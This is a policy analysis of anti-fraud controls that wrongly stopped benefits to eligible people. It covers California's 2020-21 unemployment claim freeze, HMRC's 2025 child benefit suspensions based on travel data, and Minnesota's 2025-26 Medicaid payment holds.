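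When those people complained publicly in early October, EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000 accounts, again without any analysis. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud. By 10 December EDD had verified only about 7,500 of the cardholders, although an outside consultant had rated 72,000 of the accounts low-risk. Public anger had pushed EDD towards paying people without checking their claims, and would soon push the agency towards stopping payments in the same way.

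### A fraud score for nearly 10 million claims

In late November nine district attorneys announced that criminals had claimed hundreds of millions of dollars in the names of prisoners. In December EDD hired Pondera, a fraud-detection firm owned by Thomson Reuters. According to TPG Online Daily, the governor's emergency office said the state's district attorneys had recommended Thomson Reuters.

Pondera's software gave a fraud score to nearly 10 million claims filed before ID.me was available, and it flagged about 3.5 million. EDD had already disqualified nearly 2 million of those, and it then suspended another 1.4 million (Insurance Journal, 2021). The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) reported that EDD began notifying people on 6 January, after it had stopped their payments. EDD directed 1.1 million of these claimants to ID.me and sent paper requests to another 100,000. It disqualified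 the remaining 200,000 or sent them a questionnaire (Paso Robles Daily News).

The Employment Development Department (EDD) has published the kinds of signals the software can use, but not how much each one counted. Its *Fraud Tools Assessment*, which covers the period to the end of 2022, lists home, IP and e-mail addresses shared by several claimants, records of deaths and imprisonment, and patterns of behaviour. Some of these are much stronger evidence of fraud than others. A claim in a dead person's name is almost certainly false, but two claims from one address may come from a couple who both lost their jobs.

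The Legislative Analyst's Office said at the time that it was unclear what information the state had used to select the claims. EDD later acknowledged that some of the vendor's information was proprietary and that EDD would have to renegotiate its contract to get everything it needed to evaluate the tool. The campaign group EPIC (2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Thomson Reuters over its fraud software. EPIC argues that because the company controlled the code, agencies and claimants often could not find out why an alert had appeared.

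### At least 600,000 of the frozen claims belonged to real people

The Legislative Analyst's Office found that at least 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims sent to ID.me were legitimate. It later explained to legislators that these were workers who had gone through the verification system to unfreeze their accounts (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022). The figure is therefore a count, not an estimate from a sample, and it excludes legitimate claimants who failed to get through verification.

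Passing an identity check does not prove that someone was out of work, so some of the 600,000 may still have been ineligible. If all of them were entitled, the precision of these flags was at most about 45%. The software may have done better over all 3.5 million claims it flagged. Its precision was 83% if all the claims outside those 600,000 were fraudulent, but they very likely were not, because EDD had disqualified huge numbers of people simply for not sending in documents.

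Less is known about the people who did not verify. *Pacific Coast Business Times' State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports how the 1.1 million claims stood on 18 February 2021:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Identity verified | about 409,000 |
| Message never opened | about 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Started but not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |
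| Not accounted for | about 90,000 |

EDD could disqualify anyone who had not verified by its 15 February deadline. The number of verified claimants eventually rose from 409,000 on 18 February to at least 600,000. If EDD had treated everyone still unverified on 18 February as a fraudster, it would have been wrong about some 190,000 people.

That leaves up to 500,000 claims. Many of these were probably false, since an identity thief has every reason to ignore such a message. Others may have belonged to people who had no reason to log in because they had used up their benefits, or who had given up on EDD. The California State Auditor found that EDD treated disqualifications for not replying as evidence that it had deterred fraud. The same assumption affects EDD's estimate of $1.3 billion in fraud in the state's regular programme. The Legislative Analyst's Office used other evidence and thought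 the true figure might be as low as $100 million.

The people who did reply often waited weeks for money. EDD first gave them 10 days to prove their identity, then extended this to 30 because the verification system was overloaded (ABC7). EDD told lawmakers that restoring payments took another 10 to 13 days on average after verification (ABC10). It could not say how much it withheld because it did not know who would have qualified each week.

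### The state's finances explain ordinary denials better than the freeze

The Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), argues that the way California pays for unemployment insurance encourages the Employment Development Department (EDD) to refuse claims. Employers fund the benefits through a state tax on the first $7,000 of each worker's wages. The rate varies from 1.5% to 6.2%, or $105 to $434 a year per worker, and rises when an employer's former workers draw benefits. Employers therefore save money when EDD denies those workers' claims. EDD publishes a guide for employers, *Managing Unemployment Insurance Costs*, and an "Employer Bill of Rights", but no corresponding document for workers.

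The federal government pays most of EDD's operating costs and presses it to avoid errors and overpayments, which encourages long reviews. States face no penalty for missing the federal targets, though, which may weaken this pressure. EDD may also feel it has to limit spending because the state's benefit fund never builds up enough reserves for a recession.

The main evidence of a problem is EDD's high reversal rate. Between 2019 and 2021, judges overturned more than half of EDD's decisions to deny or limit benefits when workers appealed, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country. Employers who appealed won about as often in California (32%) as elsewhere (35%), which makes it less likely that California's judges were simply more generous to workers and more likely that the problem lay in EDD's denials. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that wrongful denials left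 $500 million to $1 billion a year unpaid.

EDD handled missing documents even worse. During the pandemic it disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, almost all because identity documents had not arrived or staff had not processed them in time. Each field office then had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached an employee. About 200,000 people appealed, and 78% won. The legislature had ordered weekly reports on how many people EDD found ineligible, but EDD reported only 705,000 because it left out these disqualifications.

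EDD's habits explain the freeze better than financial incentives do. Almost all the suspected fraud was in programmes that the federal government paid for in full, so stopping those payments saved little money for California's employers or its benefit fund. In September 2020, a team appointed by the governor described a culture at EDD in which fear of fraud overrode everything else. Staff were examining about 40% of applicants' identities by hand, and they found one fraudulent claim for every 500 they selected for closer review. The resulting backlog reached 1.7 million claims.

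Public anger then gave managers a reason to act at once. *How California mistreated its working families* (2022), an opinion column in CalMatters, argues that embarrassment over the fraud made them go "overboard". The timing fits this account, since the district attorneys made their announcement in November, auditors were pressing EDD about suspicious addresses by December, and the freeze followed within weeks. But this is an inference from timing, and managers who had just discovered theft on this scale might have frozen claims even without the publicity.

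### A quick freeze could have stopped fewer real claims

The California State Auditor criticised EDD mainly for acting too slowly. Auditors found 12 claims still active in mid-December at an address already on a list of suspicious ones. Those claims had drawn more than $300,000. EDD's director, Nancy Farias, told legislators in 2022 that dropping the anti-fraud tools would be a mistake and that people underestimated the amount of identity theft (KERO's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*).

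The freeze's savings are hard to estimate. EDD said that all its measures together had prevented up to $60 billion in false payments by January 2021 (Lake County News' *Employment Development Department provides unemployment insurance program updates*). Government Technology's *Thomson Reuters Uses Pondera in New Anti-Fraud Tool* reports that Thomson Reuters credited its own technology with the whole $60 billion. EDD's later review credits the Thomson Reuters tool with about $10.5 billion over 2020 and 2021, but does not explain how EDD decided which stopped claims were fraudulent.

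The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that EDD could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying them. This would have spared many real claimants, but it would also have given thieves another month of payments. At $330 a week, the average benefit in the state's regular programme, paying 500,000 unverified claims for 30 more days would cost about $707 million. Stopping payment on 600,000 real claims for three weeks would withhold about $594 million, although EDD could pay that money later. Both sums are too high if many of the claimants had already used up their benefits, but they make it hard to dismiss EDD's wish to act quickly.

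A staged check could have largely avoided this choice. EDD could have immediately stopped claims in the names of dead people and prisoners, and those from addresses with hundreds of claimants. It could then have given everyone else ten days' notice, in batches that ID.me could handle. Under the same assumptions as before, paying all 500,000 unverified claims for ten more days would have cost at most $236 million, and less once EDD had removed the most obvious frauds.

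EDD did not have the staff to check the claims by hand. At the start of the pandemic it could process about 2,000 a day, so 1.1 million would have taken 550 days. But it could have tested the flags before relying on them by asking a random 400 of the flagged claimants to verify their identity. It would probably have learned within a couple of weeks that a large share of them were real. The auditors found that EDD had not measured the accuracy of any of its fraud tools.

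California's Employment Development Department (EDD) seems to have flagged fraud far more precisely in a later scheme against the state's disability insurance, when it suspended tens of thousands of medical providers' accounts. EDD reported that only about 1,100 of them, or 3%, passed ID.me's identity check. Some real doctors may have ignored the request to verify their identity, but the difference from the unemployment claims is very large.

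### California kept the software

In 2022 the governor requested $29.8 million for six anti-fraud contracts. The Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to reject the two with Thomson Reuters, because the freeze had harmed several hundred thousand people and ID.me already offered substantial protection. The Employment Development Department (EDD) continued to use Thomson Reuters' software, and in January 2022 it adjusted the software's rules to affect fewer legitimate claimants. EDD's undated *Fraud Tools Assessment Annual Report* describes the software as a screen for new claims and announces that another company, Socure, will gradually replace ID.me.

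A 2021 law requires EDD to tell people how to correct errors on their claims before it disqualifies them for those errors. In August 2023 the State Auditor put EDD on its list of high-risk agencies, partly because judges still overturned many of its decisions (California Insider's *California's Employment Department Listed as 'High Risk' by State Auditor*). EDD replied that the criticism relied on outdated information (InsuranceNewsNet's *Auditor slams California unemployment agency, calls it 'high-risk' due to pandemic-era fraud*).

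Another 2021 law requires EDD to report every year on how well its fraud tools work. In the review covering 2022, EDD says it tests the Thomson Reuters software by comparing its flags with the final decision on each claim. EDD also confirms that the software has all eight features on a checklist and reports how many fraudulent claims the software prevented, but not how many legitimate claims it stopped.

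## United Kingdom: child benefit stopped on travel records

Unlike California, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, tested its fraud flags on a sample of claims before relying on them. The test went well, but HMRC then dropped one of the checks it had used. Between August and October 2025, it stopped child benefit for 23,794 people who, according to travel records, seemed to have left the country. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money, according to a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

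Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. A family with two children gets £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from a parent between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying a family that emigrated years ago. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports HMRC's estimate that all fraud and error in the benefit came to £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending. The auditor qualified HMRC's accounts over these overpayments in 2023–24 and 2024–25.

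### Airline lists record journeys that people meant to make

In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, about using its travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. The data come mainly from passenger details that airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel operators must send before departure, so someone who falls ill and misses a flight can still appear in the records as having left.

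Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving the country, and the system that the Home Office uses for sharing data has no records of people entering the country. HMRC and the Home Office therefore had to infer absences by looking for a departure without a return in passenger lists, at first only those for flights. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* includes an interview with Michael Boylan, who flew from London to France at Easter with his wife and daughter and came home by ferry. Airline data would show such a family leaving but not returning.

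Travel records posed a particular problem in Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of Belfast but return through the Republic of Ireland and drive home across a land border that has no passenger lists.

The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel records could not establish where someone lived and should be used only to prompt further enquiries.

### In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records first

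The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the two departments to share the data, required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as death or an existing investigation.

Experienced staff then looked up the other 4,183 in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If the records showed a continuing British job during or after the supposed absence, HMRC left the person alone. This took some judgement, because company pensions also appear in PAYE, and a company director or an employee of an international firm may be paid in Britain while living elsewhere. The check also missed self-employed people. Even so, it cleared 527 claimants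 before they received a letter or lost any money.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, immediately suspending their payments and asking them to prove that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks. The National Audit Office says the pilot prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments, although the Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to an MP, gives £17 million.

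HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments at the start. But the other 39%, or 1,411 people, were entitled to the benefit and went without it while they gathered their documents. The 61% may also include some eligible people, because HMRC ended the claims of those who did not reply.

The forecast based on the pilot was very attractive. HMRC expected to save £366 million over five years by finding about 75,000 ineligible claims. This is close to what the sample suggests: 2,245 ineligible claims among 200,000 claimants would mean about 77,000 among 6.9 million families. Together with some smaller controls, HMRC expected to save £389 million at a cost of £28 million. Its return on investment, the fraud and error prevented for each pound spent, was therefore

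£389 million / £28 million ≈ 14.

The Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect a ratio of at least 3. HMRC could have spent about £130 million, more than four times its planned budget, and still have met that minimum, so the cost of a payroll check was hardly an obstacle. The calculation also leaves out harm to eligible people whose payments stop, so a control that suspends 14,000 of them scores the same as one that suspends none if both find the same amount of fraud for the same money.

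### HMRC dropped the payroll check because it lacked experienced staff

HMRC had planned to use staff who knew compliance work from tax credits, an older benefit that closed in April 2025. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. HMRC considered the PAYE check too complicated for them to do at the start and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped.

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff took this decision at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC's internal audit later found that it had been taken at the wrong level, with too little scrutiny or challenge, and that nobody had formally assessed the risks. HMRC had not made any one senior official accountable for the project. It told the National Audit Office that the workshop staff had "felt empowered" to decide.

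At the same workshop, HMRC changed the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there keep their right to child benefit under the treaty on Britain's withdrawal from the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. So HMRC sent everyone who had travelled to these countries, including British citizens who had gone on holiday, a form with 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 5 pages and 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC did not test the longer form or ask its own customer service specialists about it. It could not tell the auditors how many people received the form, but believes they were the majority.

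The third change was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout data covered five years. The share of claimants whom the Home Office matched stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the rollout had begun.

Simon Pilbrow's case shows why both the payroll check and the shorter period mattered. He told The Detail that he had taken his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying out of and back into Heathrow. In October 2025 HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his benefit. A search of the previous 12 months would not have included the trip. He worked at Tesco, so his payroll record would have shown he was in Britain.

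The longer period caused another kind of error, in which HMRC questioned parents about an absence that had ended before the child was born. The number of wrong flags added by the change is hard to determine because the overall match rate barely changed.

A board of officials and outside experts, which oversees data sharing under the Digital Economy Act, recommended the wider rollout after seeing the results of the pilot. HMRC submitted its proposal in June, a month after the workshop, and received final approval in July without mentioning that it had already decided not to use the process that produced those results. HMRC considered the changes internal matters outside the board's remit, and the rules did not require it to report them. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes.

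HMRC says that staff, not software, decided to open each enquiry, suspend each payment and end each claim. Whether the law treats such a decision as automated depends on how much the person really decides. The workshop had removed the best contrary evidence from what officials saw before they suspended a payment. There is no sign that they ignored contrary evidence because they trusted a computer too much.

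### HMRC counted ineligible claims but not the wait for payment

During the rollout, HMRC tracked how many enquiries it opened, how many claims complied with the rules and how much money it saved. It had no measure or target for claimants' experience. It could count their telephone calls, but it recorded complaints and appeals only for all its child benefit checks together.

The rollout started slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, and this period could have served as a second pilot. But claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC began to expand in mid-September, when few of them could have completed the process. Weekly calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act, as calls increased and MPs and journalists began to raise cases. But in the week beginning 20 October it opened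 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week.

Many claimants had to find return tickets, bank statements, a letter from a school and a summary of medical records. James Willis, an electrical engineer from Devon, lost his benefit after a short trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. He told The Detail that HMRC wanted medical evidence for his two-year-old son, who had not been ill and had no reason to see a doctor. HMRC warned him that payments might take up to ten weeks to restart after it received his documents.

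At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It trained the temporary staff to run a simpler PAYE check and restarted 5,327 payments automatically. It apologised, let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, and gave them another four weeks to send evidence. According to the Treasury, HMRC decided on 29 October to restore the check and completed it for all open cases on 14 November. A claimant with two children whose payments stopped on 1 October and who was cleared by then would have gone without about £280, at 2026–27 rates, before HMRC paid it back.

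HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible people had waited for their money. It pointed instead to the low number of complaints and to the compensation it had paid by April 2026, a total of £3,200 to 51 people, or about one in 280 of those it found eligible. But HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and most recipients would first have had to complain, so the small total is a poor guide to how many people had trouble paying for food or spent a day printing bank statements.

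The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC make sure its performance measures, targets and data let it monitor claimants' experience alongside its success in finding ineligible claims. At a minimum, managers would need to see each week how many eligible people had lost their payments and for how long. The auditors also recommended that HMRC work out what staff a control needs and, if it can't get them, reassess the risks, costs and benefits before going ahead. Marks has said HMRC will carry out all of the recommendations.

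### Six in ten suspended claimants were eligible

The share of correct flags depends on which cases are in the total and when HMRC counted them.

| Stage | Cases counted | Eligible | Ineligible | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, enquiries opened | 3,656 | 39% | 61% | National Audit Office |
| Pilot, matches investigated | 4,183 | 46% | 54% | National Audit Office |
| Rollout, matches investigated, April 2026 | 23,794 | 59% | 38% | National Audit Office |
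| Rollout, cases closed by 27 July 2026 | about 23,700 | 61% | 39% | Marks |
| Rollout in Northern Ireland, by 27 July 2026 | 826 | 90% | 10% | Marks |

Comparing 61% with 38% would make the rollout look worse than it should, because staff on the pilot removed people with British jobs before opening enquiries. To correct for this, the National Audit Office added the 527 people the payroll check had cleared back into the pilot's total, which gives 54%.

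Both totals now include people with British jobs, so the missing check cannot by itself explain why the share fell from 54% to 38%. HMRC attributes the difference to the telephone confirmations, and the auditors agree that these probably made it easier to establish eligibility. HMRC also says its simplified PAYE check was less thorough than the original and favoured claimants. If so, some of the people counted as eligible may have left the UK. The five-year search may also have produced more mistaken matches.

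Checking payroll records before opening enquiries would still have spared 5,327 claimants. HMRC would have suspended 18,467 people instead of 23,794, and about 49% of those suspended would have been ineligible. But about 8,800 other eligible people would still have lost their payments, because HMRC suspended the benefit before hearing from the claimant, as it had in the pilot. That earlier decision caused most of the wrongful suspensions but attracted less criticism than the decision to drop the payroll check.

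In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people under enquiry were eligible. MPs asked how HMRC had failed to foresee that people might fly from Belfast and come home through Dublin. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, replied that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases there, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases are plenty to reveal an error rate near 90% if someone examines them separately. More likely, nobody did, or the payroll check had already cleared many of the people affected. The problem had little effect on the national result, since the ineligible share would be 40% instead of 39% without the Northern Ireland cases.

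### Early figures made the match look worse than it was

In January 2026 Dunton reported, citing HMRC figures, that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 people, or 71% of those whose payments it had suspended, and had found only 1,109 claims non-compliant, just under 5%. Another 5,600 cases were still open. Marks told MPs that these people had not responded and that HMRC considered them to have left the country.

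The order in which HMRC closed cases explains most of the later change. People who lived in Britain had good reason to telephone, and HMRC could clear others by checking payroll records, so it had completed 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December. It made most of its decisions against claimants in January and February, after they had missed their deadlines or sent evidence that did not satisfy it. The ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February, then fell slightly as HMRC reconsidered some cases. Marks expects it to fall by perhaps another percentage point.

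A resumed payment also did not mean that HMRC had found the person eligible. HMRC had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December but had confirmed only about 14,400 people as eligible by July. Unless HMRC changed how it counted, it must have resumed payments to roughly 2,500 people whom it later found ineligible.

Some reports counted all the suspensions as mistakes. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) refers to 23,000 families whose benefit was wrongly stopped, although HMRC had found more than 9,000 of the claimants ineligible. The Detail first estimated that 34,000 families had lost payments, then corrected the figure to 23,489.

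HMRC's latest count of 9,300 ineligible people includes some who did not reply to it. Not replying is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because someone who has moved abroad may never see a letter sent to their UK address, but it does not prove that they emigrated. By the end of April, about 300 people had asked HMRC to reconsider, and some of them succeeded.

The National Audit Office still concluded that the pilot had shown the data match to be effective, and said the experience should not deter HMRC from trying new methods. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved about £60 million. That is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claims then thought ineligible, or 2.7 years of payments for two children. The estimate must therefore include much more than the few months of benefit that HMRC stopped paying in 2025–26. It depends partly on how long the claimants would otherwise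 have kept claiming, which nobody can observe.

### Savings targets may explain why HMRC did not wait

HMRC told the auditors that it dropped the upfront check because of staffing. Its first public explanation was vaguer. Dunton (2025), in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, quotes Marks telling MPs that HMRC had excluded the check "to streamline the process". The two explanations are compatible, since leaving out a task that the available staff cannot do streamlines the work. Neither mentions a savings target, and no published document or witness connects the workshop's decision with one.

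The government had nevertheless counted on the savings before the pilot finished. HM Treasury's *Autumn Budget 2024 Policy Costings* (2024), published that October, includes a measure to hire 180 more staff to tackle fraud and error in child benefit and a childcare scheme. The independent budget forecaster certified the costings, and the expected savings had better evidence behind them than Robodebt's. HMRC assumed it would save £128 million in 2025–26 by finding 20,475 ineligible claims. At the pilot's rate, that would take about 33,600 enquiries, nine times as many as the pilot had opened. HMRC had meant to start in April 2025 but began in August, which left eight months to do a year's work.

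A savings target does not explain well why an agency would want to skip this check. Michigan and Australia could charge people a debt when they didn't answer a question, so less checking produced more recoveries on paper. HMRC gained almost nothing by suspending a supermarket worker in Surrey, because it had to answer his calls, read his bank statements and then pay him back. Between August and February, its staff handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. An agency that wanted the most savings per staff hour would have kept the check, so that staff could spend their time on claimants who were more likely to have left.

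The target better explains why HMRC went ahead in August. HMRC could have waited for the tax credits staff, or first trained the temporary workers to do a simpler check, as it did within a few weeks that autumn. Waiting would have reduced the savings it reported in the first year, and it had no measure of the harm from starting too early. This is an inference, and the workshop may simply have underestimated how many eligible people the travel data would flag. HMRC's equality assessment had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for these people.

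### The restart had better checks and a smaller savings forecast

HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026. It now checks PAYE records before opening an enquiry and gives claimants at least a month to respond before it suspends the benefit. If they don't reply, it suspends the benefit and allows them another month before making a decision. The new form has 6 pages, and HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools or doctors. Claimants have been able to send evidence online since April.

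HMRC also made the flags more selective. The Home Office's matching now includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains, and HMRC removes from the flagged cases people in Northern Ireland who left through the Republic and parents whose child was born after the absence. HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week at first. A separate team checked how every case was handled, and staff telephoned claimants to ask whether they understood the process.

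By 27 July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases, the claimant was ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with 39% in the first rollout, but that figure includes the 5,327 people whom a payroll check later cleared, and people like them are no longer counted. Without them, the first rollout's share would be about 51%, so the new flags so far look about as precise as the old ones would have been with the payroll check. The result could still change a great deal, because HMRC has closed only about one in six of the new cases, and in the first rollout eligible people's cases closed first. The clearest improvement is that eligible claimants who reply on time keep being paid.

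In June the National Audit Office reported that HMRC expected the long-term savings to remain broadly unchanged. But on 2 September Marks told MPs that the savings would probably be lower than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and that HMRC would publish new estimates for the Autumn Budget 2026.

Marks also wrote that HMRC was working with the Home Office to limit the loss of savings, and that one proposal was to search a longer period for people who might have left. This proposal links the forecast to the choice of whom to investigate more directly than anything in the published record of the May 2025 workshop. HMRC intends to exclude absences that ended before the person claimed child benefit, and to avoid investigating people twice over the same absence. A longer search can find emigrants whom a 12-month search would miss, but it can also lead to more cases like Pilbrow's, in which a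 missing return flight from years ago was the only reason for suspicion.

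## Minnesota and the federal campaign against benefit fraud since 2025

Minnesota believed that missing a federal deadline in May 2026 could cost it $2 billion a year in Medicaid money, whereas HMRC would have risked only a smaller first-year saving by postponing its child benefit checks. Medicaid is the health insurance that the federal government and the states jointly fund for people with low incomes or disabilities. To meet the deadline, the Minnesota Department of Human Services (DHS) told 3,411 care businesses that it was removing them from the programme, including some whose applications it had not finished reading. DHS resumed payments to most of the 3,411 businesses within two weeks.

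The fraud at issue is by providers, the businesses that bill Medicaid for services such as home care, autism therapy and transport to medical appointments. Their patients, who were not accused of anything, lose care when an honest provider cannot pay its staff.

### The proven frauds were large and the estimates far larger

Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota non-profit, used fake meal sites to steal nearly $250 million from a food programme for needy children. Medicaid had serious fraud too, and in 2025 the state closed one of its services, Housing Stabilization Services, because so many providers were cheating.

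Nobody knows how much fraud there has been in total. Joe Thompson, a former federal prosecutor who handled several of the cases, suspected that at least $9 billion paid since 2018 for 14 services the state considers high-risk was fraudulent, according to Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026). Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota released a report about social services fraud* put the alleged fraud uncovered by then at closer to $200 million. Prosecutors charge only what they think they can prove, so the lower figure probably leaves out a lot of fraud. But Thompson's figure, which is 45 times as large, is a suspicion rather than the result of an audit. President Trump has claimed $19 billion, but DHS says no agency has produced evidence for that number.

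The case for checking before payment is easier to make nationally. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395, "Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud"* (2026) cites GAO's estimate that federal agencies lose between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. It also states that weak checks before payment, especially letting applicants vouch for themselves, contributed directly to the pandemic losses. GAO's range is wide and covers the whole federal government, so it doesn't provide a fraud rate for Medicaid in Minnesota. But even the lower figure would justify spending a great deal on prevention.

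The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, also reports a high return on its own controls. According to MeriTalk, CMS reports that they saved $41.9 billion in Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people, in fiscal year 2025, or $22.30 for every dollar spent. CMS uses more than 300 models to monitor providers' behaviour, and an official said that staff assess the alerts before the agency acts. About 68% of the savings are avoided costs, which include automated claim denials and the removal of providers, so the true return depends on how many of those denials and removals were correct.

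### Washington froze money before and after approving Minnesota's plan

On 5 December 2025, CMS asked Minnesota for a plan to correct its fraud controls. Minnesota DHS's *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026) gives the state's account of what followed. Minnesota submitted a plan on 31 December. On 6 January, Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, rejected it in a social media video and announced that he would withhold $2 billion until an acceptable plan was in place. The state sent a revised plan on 30 January.

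On 25 February Oz and Vice President JD Vance announced a further measure, the deferral of $259 million. A deferral pauses the federal share of money a state has already spent, and the state must show that the spending was allowable. Oz said CMS would release the money only after Minnesota proposed and acted on a comprehensive plan. But when a judge asked on 12 March what the revised plan lacked, the government's lawyer replied, "I wish I could tell you." He added that he didn't think it was relevant to the case.

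CMS approved the plan a week later and paused the $2 billion withholding while Minnesota carried out the plan. The deferred money stayed frozen, and by July two more deferrals had brought the total to about $550 million. In October CMS acknowledged that Minnesota had met every milestone so far. A state in this position has a strong reason to avoid new complaints from CMS, but it cannot count on getting its money back by doing the work well.

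Trump signed Executive Order 14395, *Establishing the Task Force To Eliminate Fraud* (Federal Register, 2026), on 16 March, during this dispute. The order creates a task force under Vance. Agencies had 30 days to list the transactions most open to fraud and suggest ways to protect them. The task force had 60 days to coordinate the adoption of minimum anti-fraud requirements, and each member had 90 days to submit a "measurable implementation plan". The task force must also look for ways to withhold federal funds from states with inadequate controls, and help agencies decide when suspected fraud justifies pausing payments.

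The order does not require agencies to measure or correct wrongful denials. Trump promises in its opening section to protect benefits for eligible Americans, but an agency could meet all three deadlines without counting how many honest people or businesses its controls had stopped.

The order came two months after federal officials made their threats, so it cannot have caused Minnesota's rush, but it shows how the administration hoped to apply similar pressure elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how far agencies may pause funding over a perceived risk of fraud, and expects that states may sue if agencies withhold money already awarded.

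Democrats have complained that Medicaid money had been threatened or deferred only in states run by their party (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *State Medicaid directors defend program integrity as Dems cry foul*). The administration says the campaign covers the whole country.

### Optum's tests look for broken rules and odd billing

Minnesota had started its own controls before CMS asked for a plan. In October 2025 it hired Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, to review claims in the 14 high-risk services before the state paid them. The price was $2.3 million for one year (Minnesota Reformer, 2026). Nothing reported about the contract suggests that it gives Optum a financial reason to refuse claims. Medicare's WISeR model does give contractors such a reason, because it pays them a share of the spending they prevent.

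Optum's *Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) lists 116 tests for broken billing rules and 67 for excessive behaviour. One flags providers that bill more than 24 hours of timed services in a day, another flags travel billed at over two and a half hours, and a third flags claims without the required authorisation. According to Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026), the company wrote the tests with the help of an AI tool that turned the state's policies into database queries. Its analysts then met state officials to check their understanding of the rules. These tests are easier to question than a secret risk score, because someone can at least ask which rule a claim appears to break.

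The state decides what happens after a flag. According to Connolly (2026), in *House Human Services Committee Hearing*, Optum takes about five days to screen a batch of claims. DHS staff then spend about five days looking at each flagged claim individually. They can release it, ask the provider for case notes, contact the patient to find out whether the service took place, or refer the case to the department's inspector general. (John Connolly was then DHS's deputy commissioner and later ran the department.)

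Minnesota had built an upfront check into the process, whereas most of the agencies in the earlier cases had removed theirs or never had one. The harm came from how quickly the state introduced the check.

### DHS held every payment to make time for the review

On 30 December 2025 Minnesota DHS suspended all payments in the 14 services, whether or not Optum had flagged the claims. Its *Prepayment Review November 2025 roundtable* (2025) had warned providers that the agency might pause claims for up to 90 days. But many providers had understood that it would hold only suspicious claims, and they learned otherwise a few days before they expected to be paid.

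DHS had been paying providers every two weeks for claims from the previous two weeks. It said it needed more time for the two reviews and would now pay one cycle later, which Connolly called a one-time delay. Optum and the state had only agreed on 24 November to screen claims before payment, and Optum delivered its first results on 31 December, the day after the suspension.

Optum found that Minnesota's payment system had no status for holding a claim during an investigation, and that adding one could take several months. DHS did not give this as its reason for stopping everything, but the lack of such a status must have made it harder to hold back just a few suspicious claims.

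The delay affected patients quickly. Melissa Berg, a paid carer for a disabled friend, told Minnesota Reformer that some of her colleagues had stopped coming to work because their agency could not promise to pay them. The agency's owner, Zak Mohamed, was trying to look after clients himself. He had 45 clients, and many depended on carers to survive. Another home-care agency was missing more than $200,000 in payments. When payments resumed in mid-January, they did not cover claims submitted on 24 and 25 December, because DHS had moved the deadline earlier without telling providers.

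These accounts show that some people went without care, but not how many. State senator Jim Abeler, a Republican, thought the department should have paused the system and designed it with legitimate providers. He said prominent members of his party might be reluctant to criticise it for fear of seeming "pro-fraud".

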